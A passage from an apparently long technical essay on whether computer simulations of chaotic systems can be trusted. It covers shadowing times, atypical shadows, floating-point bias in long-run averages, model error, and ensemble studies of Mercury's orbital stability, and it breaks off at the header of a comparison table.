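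Hayes (2003), in *Shadowing high-dimensional Hamiltonian systems*, reports a concern that directions of this kind may be common in systems with many variables. There is some evidence for this. Viana and Grebogi (1999), in *Unstable dimension variability and synchronization of chaotic systems*, found a direction whose growth rate, measured over short periods, was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. *Heterogeneity of the Attractor of the Lorenz '96 Model* (2023) finds the unstable periodic trajectory closest to a chaotic run of a simple weather model at each moment. In one example, the number of unstable directions of the closest trajectory dropped from five to four. The average distance to the closest trajectory was 2.11 when this number changed, compared with 1.81 over the whole run.

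### How long shadows last

Timothy Sauer, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke worked out in 1997 how long shadows should last when one direction wavers between stable and unstable. Their estimate uses the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is the average growth rate of small gaps over a short stretch of the trajectory. Let m be the distance of its long-run average from zero, and let σ² measure how strongly it fluctuates. The logarithm of the distance between the run and the nearest exact trajectory then behaves like a random walk. It tends to drift back towards the noise level δ, but fluctuations sometimes carry it upwards, and the shadow ends when the distance is as large as the system itself. The average time this takes grows as

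shadowing time ∝ δ^(−2m/σ²).

If 2m/σ² is 1/2, as conjectured for the logistic map, noise of 10⁻¹⁶ gives a shadow about 10⁸ steps long, and ten more digits of precision make it 100,000 times longer. If 2m/σ² is 0.05, the same noise gives a shadow about six steps long, up to a constant factor, and ten more digits only triple its length. Extra precision therefore extends the shadow very little in the systems where shadows are shortest.

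These are averages, and individual runs can differ greatly from them. *Statistics of shadowing time in nonhyperbolic chaotic systems with unstable dimension variability* (2004) finds that the shadowing time depends sensitively on the starting state. Short times follow a power law that seems to be the same in different systems, while the probability of longer times falls exponentially at a rate that depends on the system.

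### Stars and galaxies

Motion under gravity was one of the first realistic tests of shadowing. In a 1992 study, the astronomers Gerald Quinlan and Scott Tremaine looked for shadows of a single star moving among 99 others whose positions were fixed. Hayes reports that they could shadow the star for a few tens of crossing times, where a crossing time is the average time a star takes to cross the system. Glitches tended to occur when the star passed close to another.

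Hayes repeated this with 1,000 such systems and found that shadows lasted 14 crossing times on average. The chance of a glitch was about 7% per crossing time, regardless of how long the star had already gone without one. When more stars could move, each had glitches independently of the others. The whole simulation's shadow ends at the first glitch in any star, so with M moving stars the shadows were about M times shorter.

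Simulations of galaxies usually soften gravity by replacing 1/r² in the force law with 1/(r² + ε²), so that the force stays finite when two particles meet. With ε equal to about half the average distance between neighbouring particles, the average shadow of one moving particle lasted 218 crossing times, and the shortest of 250 shadows lasted 37. With up to 25 moving particles, the average seemed to level off at around 50 crossing times. Hayes's suggested explanation is that a close encounter suddenly changes the shape of a star's orbit, and with it the directions in which errors grow or shrink, whereas under softened gravity the orbit changes shape only gradually.

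He concludes that no feasible accuracy would produce long shadows with ordinary gravity. But he says shadowing "may be too stringent a measure of error", so he does not infer that such simulations are worthless. By the same reasoning, a Solar System simulation should be hardest to shadow once Mercury's orbit becomes unstable and planets start to pass close to one another. That part of the simulation determines which planets survive.

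A simulation can also be partly trustworthy after its first glitch. In *Shadowing-based reliability decay in softened n-body simulations*, Hayes used the leapfrog integrator, which is standard for galaxies, and found that shadows lasted 280 crossing times on average when one particle moved, a 0.36% chance of a glitch per crossing time. If this rate applies to each particle separately, about 70% of them still have shadows after 100 crossing times. The simulation may therefore get the overall distribution of matter in a galaxy right, but it may miscount the stars that escape from a cluster if those stars had glitches before they escaped.

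### Shadows that are not typical

Even a perfect shadow can be misleading. A binary computer applies the doubling rule without rounding, so the trajectory that collapsed to 0 from the stored version of 0.3 was exact. It is therefore its own shadow, and it starts only about 10⁻¹⁷ away from 0.3. A shadowing theorem could hardly guarantee more, yet the trajectory still collapses. Other stored numbers typically reach 0 after about 53 steps, because they are all fractions whose denominators are powers of two, and such fractions are exactly the starting points that lead to 0. The exact trajectory from a real number chosen at random would never reach 0 and would spread its time evenly over the interval.

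*Informal Remarks on the Orbit Structure of Discrete Approximations to Chaotic Maps* (Lanford, 1998) uses the doubling map to show that a shadowing theorem guarantees a run is close to some exact trajectory, but not that this trajectory is typical. Corless proved a similar result for the Gauss map, which takes x to the fractional part of 1/x. Every computed trajectory is shadowed forever by an exact one that starts within four rounding units of the stated start. But every computed trajectory ends in a repeating cycle, which almost no exact trajectory does.

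Chandramoorthy and Wang show that the problem can arise even without the computer's limited supply of numbers. They start with a tent map on the interval from 0 to 2, with its peak at 1, then tilt it by moving the peak to 1 + s. A typical trajectory of either map spends equal time in parts of the interval of equal length. Suppose a typical trajectory of the tilted map is treated as a faulty computation of the original one. Its shadow must be to the left of 1 exactly when the tilted trajectory is to the left of 1 + s, which is a fraction (1 + s)/2 of the time. With s = 0.1, the shadow is to the left of 1 for 55% of the time, whereas a typical trajectory of the original map is there 50% of the time.

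A shadow's starting point can be atypical, even though a starting point chosen at random has probability zero of being atypical. The shadow's starting point is whichever point matches the errors, so if the errors follow a pattern, the starting point can inherit it. In the tilted example, the shadow is atypical with probability one.

How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. If s were 10⁻¹⁶, the shadow would spend only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵% more of its time on the left, too little to detect. Some errors do no harm. When Chandramoorthy and Wang enlarged the tent map instead of tilting it, almost every shadow was typical. Their more worrying example is a "plucked" tent map, whose graph looks the same as the original's but whose typical trajectories spread very unevenly over the interval. Such a small change to the law could not have had such a large effect if shadows were always typical.

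Hayes thinks atypical shadows are unlikely to be common, since otherwise ordinary simulations would often behave atypically too. Lanford found both typical and atypical behavior in simulations. For one map in double precision, the most common cycle had 27,627,856 points, and their distribution was almost indistinguishable from that of the exact map. For another map, the logistic map with factor 4 in different coordinates, 890 of 1,000 random starting points got stuck at a single point.

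### What a shadow can do for a goal

Suppose a goal assigns utility 1 if the 1,000th iterate of the logistic map from 0.3 exceeds 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a double-precision run has a shadow that stays within 10⁻⁸ of it for all 1,000 steps. The run and its shadow then give the same utility unless the run's final value is within about 10⁻⁸ of 1/2. But the goal depends on the trajectory from 0.3, and the shadow starts from a different point. Even if the two starting points differ by only 10⁻¹⁶, the utility switches between 0 and 1 about 10²⁸⁵ times as the starting point moves from one to the other. The shadow's utility therefore gives no useful evidence about the utility from 0.3.

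A second program that rounds differently may compute a trajectory that gives the opposite answer and has its own shadow. Each answer would then be correct for a different starting point near 0.3, and we couldn't use shadowing to show that either program had made a mistake.

A shadow is more useful if whoever defines the goal accepts a range of starting points. Christiano's H comes from a brain scan with some measurement error, and the person defining the goal might be equally happy with any starting state within that error. But if different states in the range lead to different answers, a shadow proves only that one of those answers is possible. It settles the goal only if every acceptable start gives the same answer, which the existence of a shadow doesn't prove. A simulated person also probably wouldn't have long shadows. A brain has a huge number of variables, and a program that makes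 yes-or-no decisions can jump abruptly between states, whereas the theorems about hyperbolic systems assume smooth laws.

For the planets, it would be useful just to prove that an outcome is possible. If a run in which Mercury hits Venus has a shadow that starts within the measurement errors, then the specified laws and the present observations allow that collision. But even if all 2,501 runs had shadows, the estimate that Mercury is lost in about 1% of futures would be right only if Mercury were lost in those shadows about as often as in exact trajectories chosen at random.

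## Do long-run statistics survive the errors that destroy trajectories?

The estimate that Mercury is lost in about 1% of futures depends on statistical fidelity, which means that the simulation gets the probabilities or averages right even though its individual trajectories are wrong. *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019) uses the Lorenz system to illustrate the usual hope that simulations have this property. A hundred programs may give a hundred different states at time 100, but the average of x² should be about the same in all of them.

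Chemists rely on the same hope in molecular dynamics, the simulation of materials atom by atom. *The Relation between Approximation in Distribution and Shadowing in Molecular Dynamics* (Tupper, 2008) describes it as an open problem why these simulations seem so reliable over long times when each computed trajectory is accurate only briefly.

### Which distribution a run settles into

An invariant measure is a probability distribution over states that the dynamics leave unchanged. For the doubling rule, the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is invariant. If we spread many points evenly over the interval and apply the rule to all of them, they are still spread evenly. But the distribution that puts all its weight on 0 is also invariant, and so is the one that puts a quarter of its weight on each of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. A chaotic system usually has infinitely many invariant measures, so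 we need a way to tell which one a typical run will follow.

The ergodic average of a readout is the limit of its average along one trajectory as the averaging time grows. An invariant measure is ergodic if the state space cannot be split into two parts that each have positive probability, with no trajectory crossing between them. Birkhoff's theorem (1931) states that for an ergodic measure, the ergodic average equals the average over the measure for almost every starting state. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero under that same measure, so for the measure that puts all its weight on 0, the theorem covers only the trajectory that starts at 0.

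A physical measure avoids this problem because it gives the correct long-run averages for a set of starting states with positive volume. A randomly chosen start therefore has some chance of being in the set. The doubling rule has only one physical measure, the uniform distribution. Many physical measures are also spread smoothly along the unstable directions, and these are called SRB measures, after Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen.

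Chandramoorthy and Wang started about a billion trajectories of the Lorenz system in a small box and ran them for 50 units of time. The distribution of their final states looked the same as the distribution of a single trajectory over 100,000 units. They also found three trajectories that repeat exactly and never follow this distribution. On these, the average of z was within 3% of the typical value of 23.67, but the average of e^(−z²/2), which depends almost entirely on rare visits to small values of z, was more than 10¹⁶ times too small. If a computed run got stuck in such a cycle, it might give a nearly correct average for one quantity and a very wrong average for another.

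A system can also have more than one physical measure, and then numerical errors may determine which one a run follows. Liao and Wang describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on the Lorenz equations, with the parameter usually set to 28 lowered to below 24.06, where the long-run motion is not chaotic. The simulation always settled at one of two points that differ only in the signs of x and y. The choice of point seemed to vary at random with the size of the time step, so even the sign of the long-run average of x depended on the step size.

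### One run or one moment

If a goal depends only on the simulation's state at a single time T, the relevant statistic is the distribution of an ensemble at time T. A long-run (ergodic) average does not always determine that distribution. Suppose every trajectory switches between the left and right halves of the state space at each step but moves chaotically within each half. Over a long run, a trajectory spends half its time on the left. But after 1,000 steps, every trajectory is back in the half where it started, so an ensemble that started on the left is entirely on the left.

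Mixing, a stronger property, rules this out. In a mixing system, any ensemble with a smooth starting distribution spreads out until it matches the invariant measure. Under the doubling rule, an ensemble 10⁻⁹ wide covers the whole interval after about 30 steps, and from then on about half of it lies above 1/2. Taylor's doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2004) introduces this approach to deterministic systems, which follows a distribution over time instead of a trajectory. An exact starting distribution gives an exact distribution at any later time.

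Some quantities are defined only for an ensemble over a limited time. *A Conjecture about Molecular Dynamics* gives the example of how widely a particle's displacement varies over a fixed interval, which cannot be written as a long-time average of the kind that shadowing is used to justify. Shadowing might not help here, because the shadows could start from systematically different points than the runs. If the shadows tended to start from points where the particle moves left, the computed statistics could be badly wrong even though every run had a shadow.

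### Why small errors can average out

A system is statistically stable if a small change in its law causes only a small change in its physical measure. Linear response is a stronger property. If we change the law by a small amount ε, the average of a smooth readout J changes as

average of J under the new law ≈ average of J under the old law + ε × R,

where R depends on J and on the kind of change, but not on ε.

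For example, we can change the doubling rule to x → 2x + ε sin(4πx), again subtracting 1 when necessary. With ε = 0.001, two trajectories that start at the same point, one under each rule, are far apart after about ten steps. But the long-run density, which was 1 everywhere, becomes approximately 1 − 2πε cos(2πx), so no part of the interval gains or loses more than about 0.6% of its share. The disturbance made at each step grows exponentially, but it pushes some trajectories up and others down, and the effects cancel in the average.

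An integrator's time step can work in the same way. *Observation-based correction of dynamical models using thermostats* explains that a long simulation of a Hamiltonian system samples an invariant measure of the slightly altered equations that the integrator effectively solves. The weight on a spring is not chaotic, but it shows how small the resulting bias can be. With h = 0.1, the symplectic method put the weight on the wrong side after 1,200 swings, but it gave a long-run average of x² of 0.50125 instead of 0.5. Its average of x times v was less accurate, at 0.025 instead of 0.

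Mathematicians have proved most about uniformly hyperbolic attractors. An attractor is a region of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in. Uniformly hyperbolic ones have SRB measures that are statistically stable and show linear response, and they are mixing unless the attractor consists of pieces that trajectories visit in turn. Warwick Tucker proved around 2000 that the Lorenz system, which is not uniformly hyperbolic, also has a physical measure, and others later proved that it is mixing. Changing a tent map's slope by ε can shift an average by about ε ln(1/ε), so tent maps are statistically stable but lack linear response. The logistic map can change more drastically. At factor 4, typical trajectories cover the whole interval, but at some factors arbitrarily close to 4, almost every trajectory settles into a repeating cycle.

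Chandramoorthy and Wang call uniform hyperbolicity a mathematical idealisation and expect most systems to violate it. Their plucked tent map also shows that keeping a map's values close to the original's is not enough to preserve its long-run statistics. One version differs from the original map by less than 0.001 at every point, but its slopes are about 1.8 and 2.2 instead of 2, and its long-run distribution is very different. Theorems about linear response require the slopes to be close too.

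The theorems may cover truncation error, which is usually a smooth change to the law, but they do not cover rounding. Rounding turns the map into a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere and so is nothing like the slope of the original map.

### Planets have no attractor

Hamiltonian systems preserve volume in the space of states, so a patch of starting states cannot shrink onto an attractor. *Approximating linear response by nonintrusive shadowing algorithms* (2020) notes that SRB measures were invented for dissipative systems, which lose energy through something like friction. Volume is an invariant measure for the planets, but planets can escape to any distance, so the available volume is infinite and we cannot turn it into a probability distribution.

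Long-run statistics can also take too long to settle. The shapes of the planets' orbits drift so slowly that an ensemble of Solar Systems is still spreading when the Sun dies, and its distribution still depends on where it started. The infinite-time average would be useless even if we knew it. Mercury's half-life is 30 to 40 billion years, so almost every run eventually loses it, and the long-run fraction of time in which it survives is zero, even though its chance of surviving 5 billion years is about 99%.

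To get that second number right, a simulation has to reproduce the rate of the slow drift. None of the theorems about attractors shows that an integrator does so.

### Small errors that bias the average

*Shadowing breakdown and large errors in dynamical simulations of physical systems* (Tim Sauer, 2002) describes a general way that tiny errors can produce errors several orders of magnitude larger in long-run averages. This happens when one direction fluctuates between stable and unstable, which is also when a true trajectory can shadow, or stay close to, the simulated one for only a short time.

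The random walk that predicts how long shadows last also predicts the size of the bias. The distance between the run and the nearest exact trajectory occasionally grows as large as the whole system, and the fraction of the time that it stays there is roughly

δ^(2m/σ²),

with the same m and σ² as in the formula for shadowing time. If the simulation is wrong in a consistent way during these excursions, the average is off by an amount proportional to this fraction. With 2m/σ² = 0.5 and double precision, the bias is about 10⁻⁸, which hardly matters. With 2m/σ² = 0.05 it is about 0.16, and ten more digits reduce it only to 0.05.

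*Shadowing breakdown and large simulation errors*, a Fields Institute talk abstract about such a scaling law, treats it as an open question whether long-term averages are accurate without shadowing. Liao and Wang repeat a warning from earlier work that, for some chaotic systems, a long simulation is not guaranteed to give even roughly correct averages. Chandramoorthy and Wang also cite examples that Sauer published in 2005, in which double-precision rounding errors significantly change the long-run distribution.

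### Long-run averages in floating-point arithmetic

Boghosian and colleagues measured this kind of failure in the generalised Bernoulli map, which multiplies a number by β and keeps the fractional part (β = 2 gives the doubling rule). The exact long-run distribution is also known for other values of β, so they could compare it with what a computer produces.

A computed trajectory always ends in a repeating cycle. They therefore found every cycle that single-precision arithmetic allows and worked out what share of the starting numbers leads to each. From this they calculated the averages that infinitely many runs of infinite length would give. These averages have no sampling error, so any remaining error must come from the arithmetic. They used x, x², x³ and so on up to x¹⁰⁰ as readouts.

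When β is an even whole number, every trajectory collapses to 0 and the averages are completely wrong. When β is odd, the errors are about a hundred times the rounding error, which is still tiny. Fractional values are the most troubling, because the results look reasonable even though they are wrong. The largest error was about 2.5% for β = 5/4, 7.5% for 3/2 and 14% for 4/3. For β = 3/2, the exact map has infinitely many cycles, but the computed map has only ten, the longest of which has 11,050 steps.

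Boghosian and colleagues argue that more digits would not help, and neither would base-3 arithmetic, fixed-point numbers or newer number formats, because any finite set of numbers leaves out most of the exact map's cycles. However, they tested only single precision and inferred the rest. Corless points out that, for the Gauss map, the longest cycle grows as the square root of the number of available values. Double precision has 29 more binary digits than single precision, so by this rule its longest cycles should be about 23,000 times as long. *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* also notes that cycles are very long in double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. More digits probably help in typical cases, but not for β = 2.

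Coveney returned to the problem with Ross Ah-Weng in 2026. They ran the logistic map from an evenly spread ensemble, varying the precision from 1 to 24 binary digits. They measured the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the largest error in the average of any readout that changes no faster than the state does. It does not limit the error in a yes-or-no readout. With 24 digits, the error in the time average fell to about 0.0005 after 95 steps, then rose towards 0.097, about 200 times higher. The error fell at first because the ensemble was settling into the right distribution, but rounding also kept merging trajectories that should have stayed apart, which eventually drove the error up. After 100 steps, more than 99.9% of the numbers the computer could represent could no longer be reached. With 23 digits the final error was smaller, 0.016, so extra precision does not always help.

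They also tested stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities chosen to make the average error zero. In the map with β equal to the golden ratio, about 1.618, the error after 10,000 steps was 0.00003 with 24 digits. With 11 digits it was 0.27, over twice as large as with ordinary rounding. Part of the problem is that some states need no rounding. For example, the logistic map takes 3/4 to exactly 3/4, so a run that lands there stays there, however the computer rounds.

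Ah-Weng and Coveney recommend many short runs over one long one. This works for an average, because a short run may already sample the right distribution. But a goal defined by the state at a fixed time T cannot use shorter runs unless the ensemble has settled well before T. Ah-Weng and Coveney also acknowledge that low precision has worked well in weather and climate models, and suggest that models with many variables may avoid the problem because they have many more possible states.

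All of these failures occur in arithmetic with a fixed number of digits. If the number of digits grows with the length of the run, as in Liao and Wang's calculations, the simulation follows the exact trajectory and so has the same averages. Being certain of the statistics therefore takes as much computation as getting the trajectory right.

### Averages that never settle

An average can appear to have converged when it hasn't. *Uncertainty quantification in classical molecular dynamics* warns that simulated molecules may give consistent results only because every run is trapped in the same energy well, a low-energy arrangement that is hard to leave. A long enough run would escape the well. In some systems, though, even the exact average never converges, however long the run.

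The standard example is Bowen's eye. Two resting points form the corners of an eye, and paths from each corner to the other form its outline. Trajectories inside the eye spiral outwards towards the outline. Each time round they pass closer to the corners, where the motion is slow, so each stay near a corner lasts longer than the last by a roughly constant factor. Suppose each stay is twice as long as the one before. At the end of a stay at the left corner, the trajectory has spent about two-thirds of all its time there. At the end of the next stay, at the right corner, that share has fallen to one-third, and it keeps swinging between these two values forever.

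A simulation might not show this. If rounding errors keep the computed trajectory at least 10⁻¹⁶ away from the outline, the stays stop getting longer, and the computed average settles on a value that the exact average never approaches.

Bowen's eye is not chaotic, but Franz Hofbauer and Gerhard Keller proved in 1990 that, for some factors in the logistic family, the averages along almost every trajectory also never settle. Shin Kiriki and Teruhiko Soma showed in 2017 that, within a broad class of smooth maps of the plane, there are maps arbitrarily close to any given one whose averages never settle for a set of starting states with positive area. A goal defined as "the long-run average" would be undefined for these trajectories. The average up to a stated time T would be defined, but whoever sets the goal would need a reason to choose that T.

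### Noise can make the long run computable

Even when a physical measure exists, there may be no algorithm to calculate it. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas studied this problem in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012). For some simple systems, a computer can follow the rule to any accuracy but cannot compute the invariant measures. The reason is much the same as for Moore's particle. If a system can imitate any computer, its long-run behaviour can encode the answer to an undecidable question.

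Braverman and colleagues proved that adding a little random noise removes the difficulty. If every step adds a random displacement of up to ε, the long-run distributions become computable for almost every value of ε. For sufficiently smooth noise, such as noise drawn from a bell curve, the computation time grows only as a power of the number of digits required.

Noise makes the trajectory of a system like Moore's harder to predict, but it also makes the long-run statistics easier to compute. Such a system stores its memory in the distant digits of its state, and noise of size ε erases any detail finer than ε. What remains behaves much like a finite system with cells about ε wide and known probabilities of moving between them, and a computer can calculate how often a finite system like this visits each cell.

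Someone specifying a goal could use this by including noise in the specification and choosing a long-run average as the readout. But that average would describe the noisy system, and in some systems it changes abruptly as the noise shrinks to zero. It also wouldn't show what one particular history leads to.

### When the model itself is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the specified law is the right one. When a simulation is meant to describe the real world, flaws in the model are likely to matter far more than numerical error, according to *Shadowing the rotating annulus. Part I* (2019). Philosophers disagree about how much such flaws undermine the probabilities calculated from a model.

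Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith (2014) took the pessimistic side in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. Laplace's demon knows the exact law and the exact state of the world and has unlimited computing power. One apprentice lacks the exact state but can still give correct probabilities by running an ensemble. A second apprentice has a slightly wrong law as well. Their example is again a population of fish. The apprentice uses the logistic map, but the true rule is

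x → 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5) × x(1 − 2x² + x³).

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in one step. But after eight steps, an ensemble that starts within 0.0001 of 0.3 lies between about 0.42 and 0.48 under the logistic map, and between 0.32 and 0.37 under the true rule. The apprentice's forecast therefore gives no probability to what happens. Frigg and colleagues conclude that probabilities from an imperfect nonlinear model can seriously mislead decision-makers, and they direct the argument at detailed climate projections. Smith and others call this sensitivity to the model the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

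Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016, in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, that the example does not show that climate projections have this problem. *An antidote for hawkmoths*, by Lucas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg (2019), examines the mathematics. Supporters of the hawkmoth effect had appealed to theorems that most systems are not structurally stable, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the law can alter the overall pattern of trajectories. Nabergall and colleagues object that structural stability concerns whether the trajectories of two systems can be matched one to one over infinite time. Two systems can fail that test and still give similar probabilities for anything we would want to forecast. It also matters whether a scientist might plausibly make the damaging changes by mistake.

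In the fish example, the forecast at step eight is as bad as Frigg and colleagues claim, but the two rules agree well in the long run. In coordinates that turn the logistic map into a tent map with slopes of 2, the true rule has slopes between 1.98 and 2.02, and the share of time it spends in any part of the interval differs from the logistic map's by only about 1%. After a few dozen steps, both ensembles have spread over the whole interval, so the apprentice's probabilities are nearly right from then on. They are badly wrong only in a middle period, when the ensembles are still narrow but have already moved apart.

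Whether long-run statistics survive depends on the kind of error. Here the true rule has the same maximum as the logistic map. If the error had lowered that maximum slightly, the true population might have settled into a repeating cycle that the apprentice's model never shows. Survival also depends on the system mixing quickly. The shapes of the planets' orbits mix so slowly that 5 billion years falls in their middle period.

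An author who specifies the law exactly can ignore this dispute, because there is no other law the simulation has to match. The dispute matters when the author uses the simulation as a stand-in for the real world or a real person.

### Simulators learned from data

Researchers increasingly train a neural network to predict a system's next state from its present one, instead of writing down the system's law. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024), Jeongjin Park, Nicole Tianjiao Yang and Nisha Chandramoorthy found that such a network can predict the next state very well on data it has not seen and still produce the wrong averages and Lyapunov exponents when it runs for a long time.

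The plucked tent map suggests why. A network that learned it instead of the ordinary tent map would never be wrong by more than 0.001 in one step, so it would do extremely well on a test of one-step predictions. But its slopes would be wrong by about 10%, and the slopes determine how trajectories spread out. Park and colleagues therefore also trained networks on the system's Jacobian, which describes how strongly each variable responds to a small change in each of the others. This made the long-run statistics much more accurate. This method requires knowing the Jacobian, which is easy for the Lorenz equations but not for a system known only through measurements. Ruoxi Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead added a training penalty for errors in the long-run distribution, which can be estimated from a long enough record.

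Ah-Weng and Coveney add that a network trained on simulated trajectories may inherit the biases of the simulation. Comparing the network with that simulation would not reveal these biases, because both would have the same wrong statistics.

Christiano's H is a simulator of this kind, since it is the simplest program that fits a set of brain measurements. A close fit would show that H responds as the person did during the scan. There is no record of anyone thinking for a million years, so nobody could check H's long-run behaviour or correct it the way Jiang and colleagues propose.

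## Have simulations of planets and stars converged on the same statistics?

Astronomers cannot check a simulation of the planets' next 5 billion years against observations, but they can check whether different simulations of the same planets give the same probabilities. Laskar and Gastineau estimated from 2,501 runs that Mercury's orbit has about a 1% chance of becoming unstable. Other groups have since repeated the experiment with different programs, time steps and coordinates. If the simulations have statistical fidelity, these choices should not change the estimated probability.

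### Two sets of coordinates

The Wisdom–Holman map moves each planet along an ellipse and adds the pull of the other planets as kicks, so the programmer has to choose what each ellipse goes around. Jacobi coordinates measure a planet's position from the centre of mass of the Sun and all the planets closer in. Democratic heliocentric coordinates measure every planet's position from the Sun, but its velocity relative to the centre of mass of the whole Solar System. The exact laws give the same motion in both systems, but a program that advances in steps makes different errors in each because they divide the motion into different parts.

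Zeebe ran 40 simulations of the next 5 billion years with a program that used heliocentric coordinates, and 40 with a different program that used Jacobi coordinates. Mercury's eccentricity passed 0.4 in 11 of the heliocentric runs and 5 of the Jacobi runs. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. He then ran each program 40 times for 500 million years, starting from a possible future state in which Mercury's eccentricity was already about 0.53. The eccentricity rose further in 17 of the heliocentric runs and 37 of the Jacobi runs, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 times.

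Heliocentric coordinates therefore seemed to make Mercury less stable in runs that started from today's orbit, though the evidence was not conclusive, and much more stable in runs that started from an eccentric one. Zeebe suspected that these coordinates hid real instabilities, so he used Jacobi coordinates for a larger ensemble of 1,600 runs, described in *Highly stable evolution of Earth’s future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015).

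### Steps that miss Mercury's closest approach

The time step can also distort the statistics. A planet on an elongated orbit moves fastest when it is closest to the Sun, and a program with long steps may pass over this part of the orbit too coarsely. Hernandez, Zeebe and Hadden (2021), in *Stepsize errors in the N-body problem*, describe how fast things happen there by an effective period,

τ = P × √((1 − e)³/(1 + e)),

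where P is the planet's orbital period and e its eccentricity. They adopt a rule from Jack Wisdom that the step should be no longer than τ/16. For Mercury this is about 3.6 days at its present eccentricity, 1.3 days at an eccentricity of 0.55, and 0.23 days at 0.85, where Mercury can meet Venus.

Longer steps can cause numerical chaos. The steps act like regular kicks, which can resonate with the planets' periods. When several of these artificial resonances overlap, the computed orbit becomes chaotic even if the true one is not. Hernandez and colleagues tested the rule on a Solar System in which Mercury's eccentricity had reached 0.84. The energy errors grew sharply once the step exceeded about τ/16, both for a simple integrator and for a more elaborate one. The effect disappeared when they removed Mercury.

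All three large ensembles at the time broke the rule to some degree. Zeebe's 1,600 runs, with four-day steps, broke it least. Laskar and Gastineau used steps of about nine days, but their integrator divides each step, so the effective length was closer to five. The 1,008 runs that Dorian Abbot and others published in 2021 used eight-day steps and broke it most. The estimated instability rates rose in the same order, from 0.6% to 0.9% to 1.2%. Hernandez and colleagues had expected this, since numerical chaos should make Mercury less stable. This is weak evidence, though, because three rates would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

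### Agreement among 9,601 runs

Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) then ran a larger test, reported in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, with two ensembles of 2,750 simulations each. One ensemble used a fixed step of 3.16 days, and the other halved its step whenever Mercury was about to break the τ/16 rule. Both used a simpler integrator than the earlier studies and left out the Moon, Pluto, tides and the Sun's flattening, some or all of which those studies had included.

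The two new ensembles agreed with each other, with Zeebe's ensemble, and with Laskar and Gastineau's throughout the 5 billion years. The 2021 ensemble with eight-day steps had significantly more instabilities than three of these four at some point between 3.75 and 4.75 billion years. This fits the warning about long steps, although a test repeated at many dates is more likely to find a difference by chance.

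Abbot and colleagues pooled the four ensembles that agreed, which gave 9,601 runs. In the pooled data, the chance that Mercury has become unstable grows almost tenfold every 2 billion years. It is about 0.01% after the first billion years and a little under 1% after five.

Not all of the pooled runs are independent. In the ensemble with the variable step, Mercury's starting positions typically differed by about a centimetre, and double precision can represent only a limited number of positions within that range, so 510 of the simulations were exact copies of others. Abbot and colleagues kept the copies because they do not favour either outcome, but they add no new information.

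Abbot and colleagues also looked for the longest safe time step. They added 1,000 massless copies of Mercury to the Solar System, spread around its orbit. With steps of up to about nine days, all of the copies kept an eccentricity below 0.8 for a million years. Nine days is about forty times the 0.23 days that the τ/16 rule requires for an eccentricity of 0.85. Abbot and colleagues think the rule is too strict here because a simulation does not have to follow Mercury accurately all the way to a collision. Once Mercury's eccentricity has stayed above 0.4 for a while, its orbit usually becomes unstable eventually, so the simulation only needs to be accurate until the eccentricity reaches 0.4. For that, the rule allows steps of up to 2.2 days. They add that the million-year test detects only errors that quickly dominate the simulation. Subtler statistics over 5 billion years may need shorter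 steps.

### Does a 32-day step give the right answer?

In *On the statistical convergence of N-body simulations of the Solar System*, Rein, Brown and Kanda (2025) tested time steps from 3 to 60 days over the full 5 billion years, using 1,200 simulations in Jacobi coordinates. They report in the abstract that steps of up to 32 days, about a third of Mercury's year, "yield physical results".

Rein and colleagues call the runs with time steps of up to 6.5 days statistically converged. About 1% of these runs became unstable, and small differences between runs grew at the same rate whatever the step. They call the runs with steps between 6.5 and 32 days "partially" converged. About 2% of these became unstable, and the differences grew faster with longer steps before levelling off at the usual value. With steps above 32 days, Mercury became unstable far more often and much earlier.

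The doubling from 1% to 2% is based on few unstable runs. The steps were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so roughly 310 runs had steps below 6.5 days and 640 had steps between 6.5 and 32 days. The two rates therefore correspond to about 3 and 13 unstable runs. With so few, chance could easily produce the difference between the rates, or hide a larger one.

The 2025 result therefore conflicts less with the earlier warning than the 32-day figure suggests. The limit for full convergence, 6.5 days, is less than twice the step that the τ/16 rule requires for Mercury's present orbit. The 2021 ensemble with eight-day steps falls in the partially converged range, where a slightly raised rate would be expected from both studies. The studies do differ on eccentric orbits, for which Rein and colleagues don't shorten the step. They argue that the rule comes from short tests with one or two planets.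 The resonances that destabilise Mercury act over much longer times than a time step, and the planets constantly move in and out of resonances, so an artificial one rarely lasts long enough to matter. Real chaos also makes the orbits wander far more than numerical errors do. Rein and colleagues warn against applying their limits to other planetary systems.

A time step short enough for one readout may be too long for another. In a separate set of runs, the rates at which the planets' orbits turn had much the same distribution after 5 billion years for every step up to 96 days, although the instability rate was already wrong above 32 days. The energy error did not reveal this problem either, since it stayed below one part in a million and looked well behaved even with 96-day steps. Rein and colleagues counted two planets as unstable when they came within about 1.5 million kilometres of each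 other. Determining whether they actually collided would require a different integrator, because no fixed step of a few days can follow such an encounter.

Reconstructing one particular history has even stricter requirements. Zeebe's program *orbitN* (2023) simulates the past 100 million years in two-day steps to resolve Mercury's closest approach to the Sun and avoid numerical chaos.

### How heliocentric coordinates protect Mercury

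None of this explained Zeebe's original puzzle, and the puzzle returned in Kaib and Raymond's study of passing stars. Mercury should have become unstable in about ten of their 1,000 control runs, but only one run lost a planet. They had used democratic heliocentric coordinates. Rein, Dey and Tamayo (2026), in *Democratic heliocentric coordinates underestimate the rate of instabilities in long-term integrations*, compared the published ensembles with new ones of their own:

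| Ensemble | Coordinates | Step in days | Runs | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
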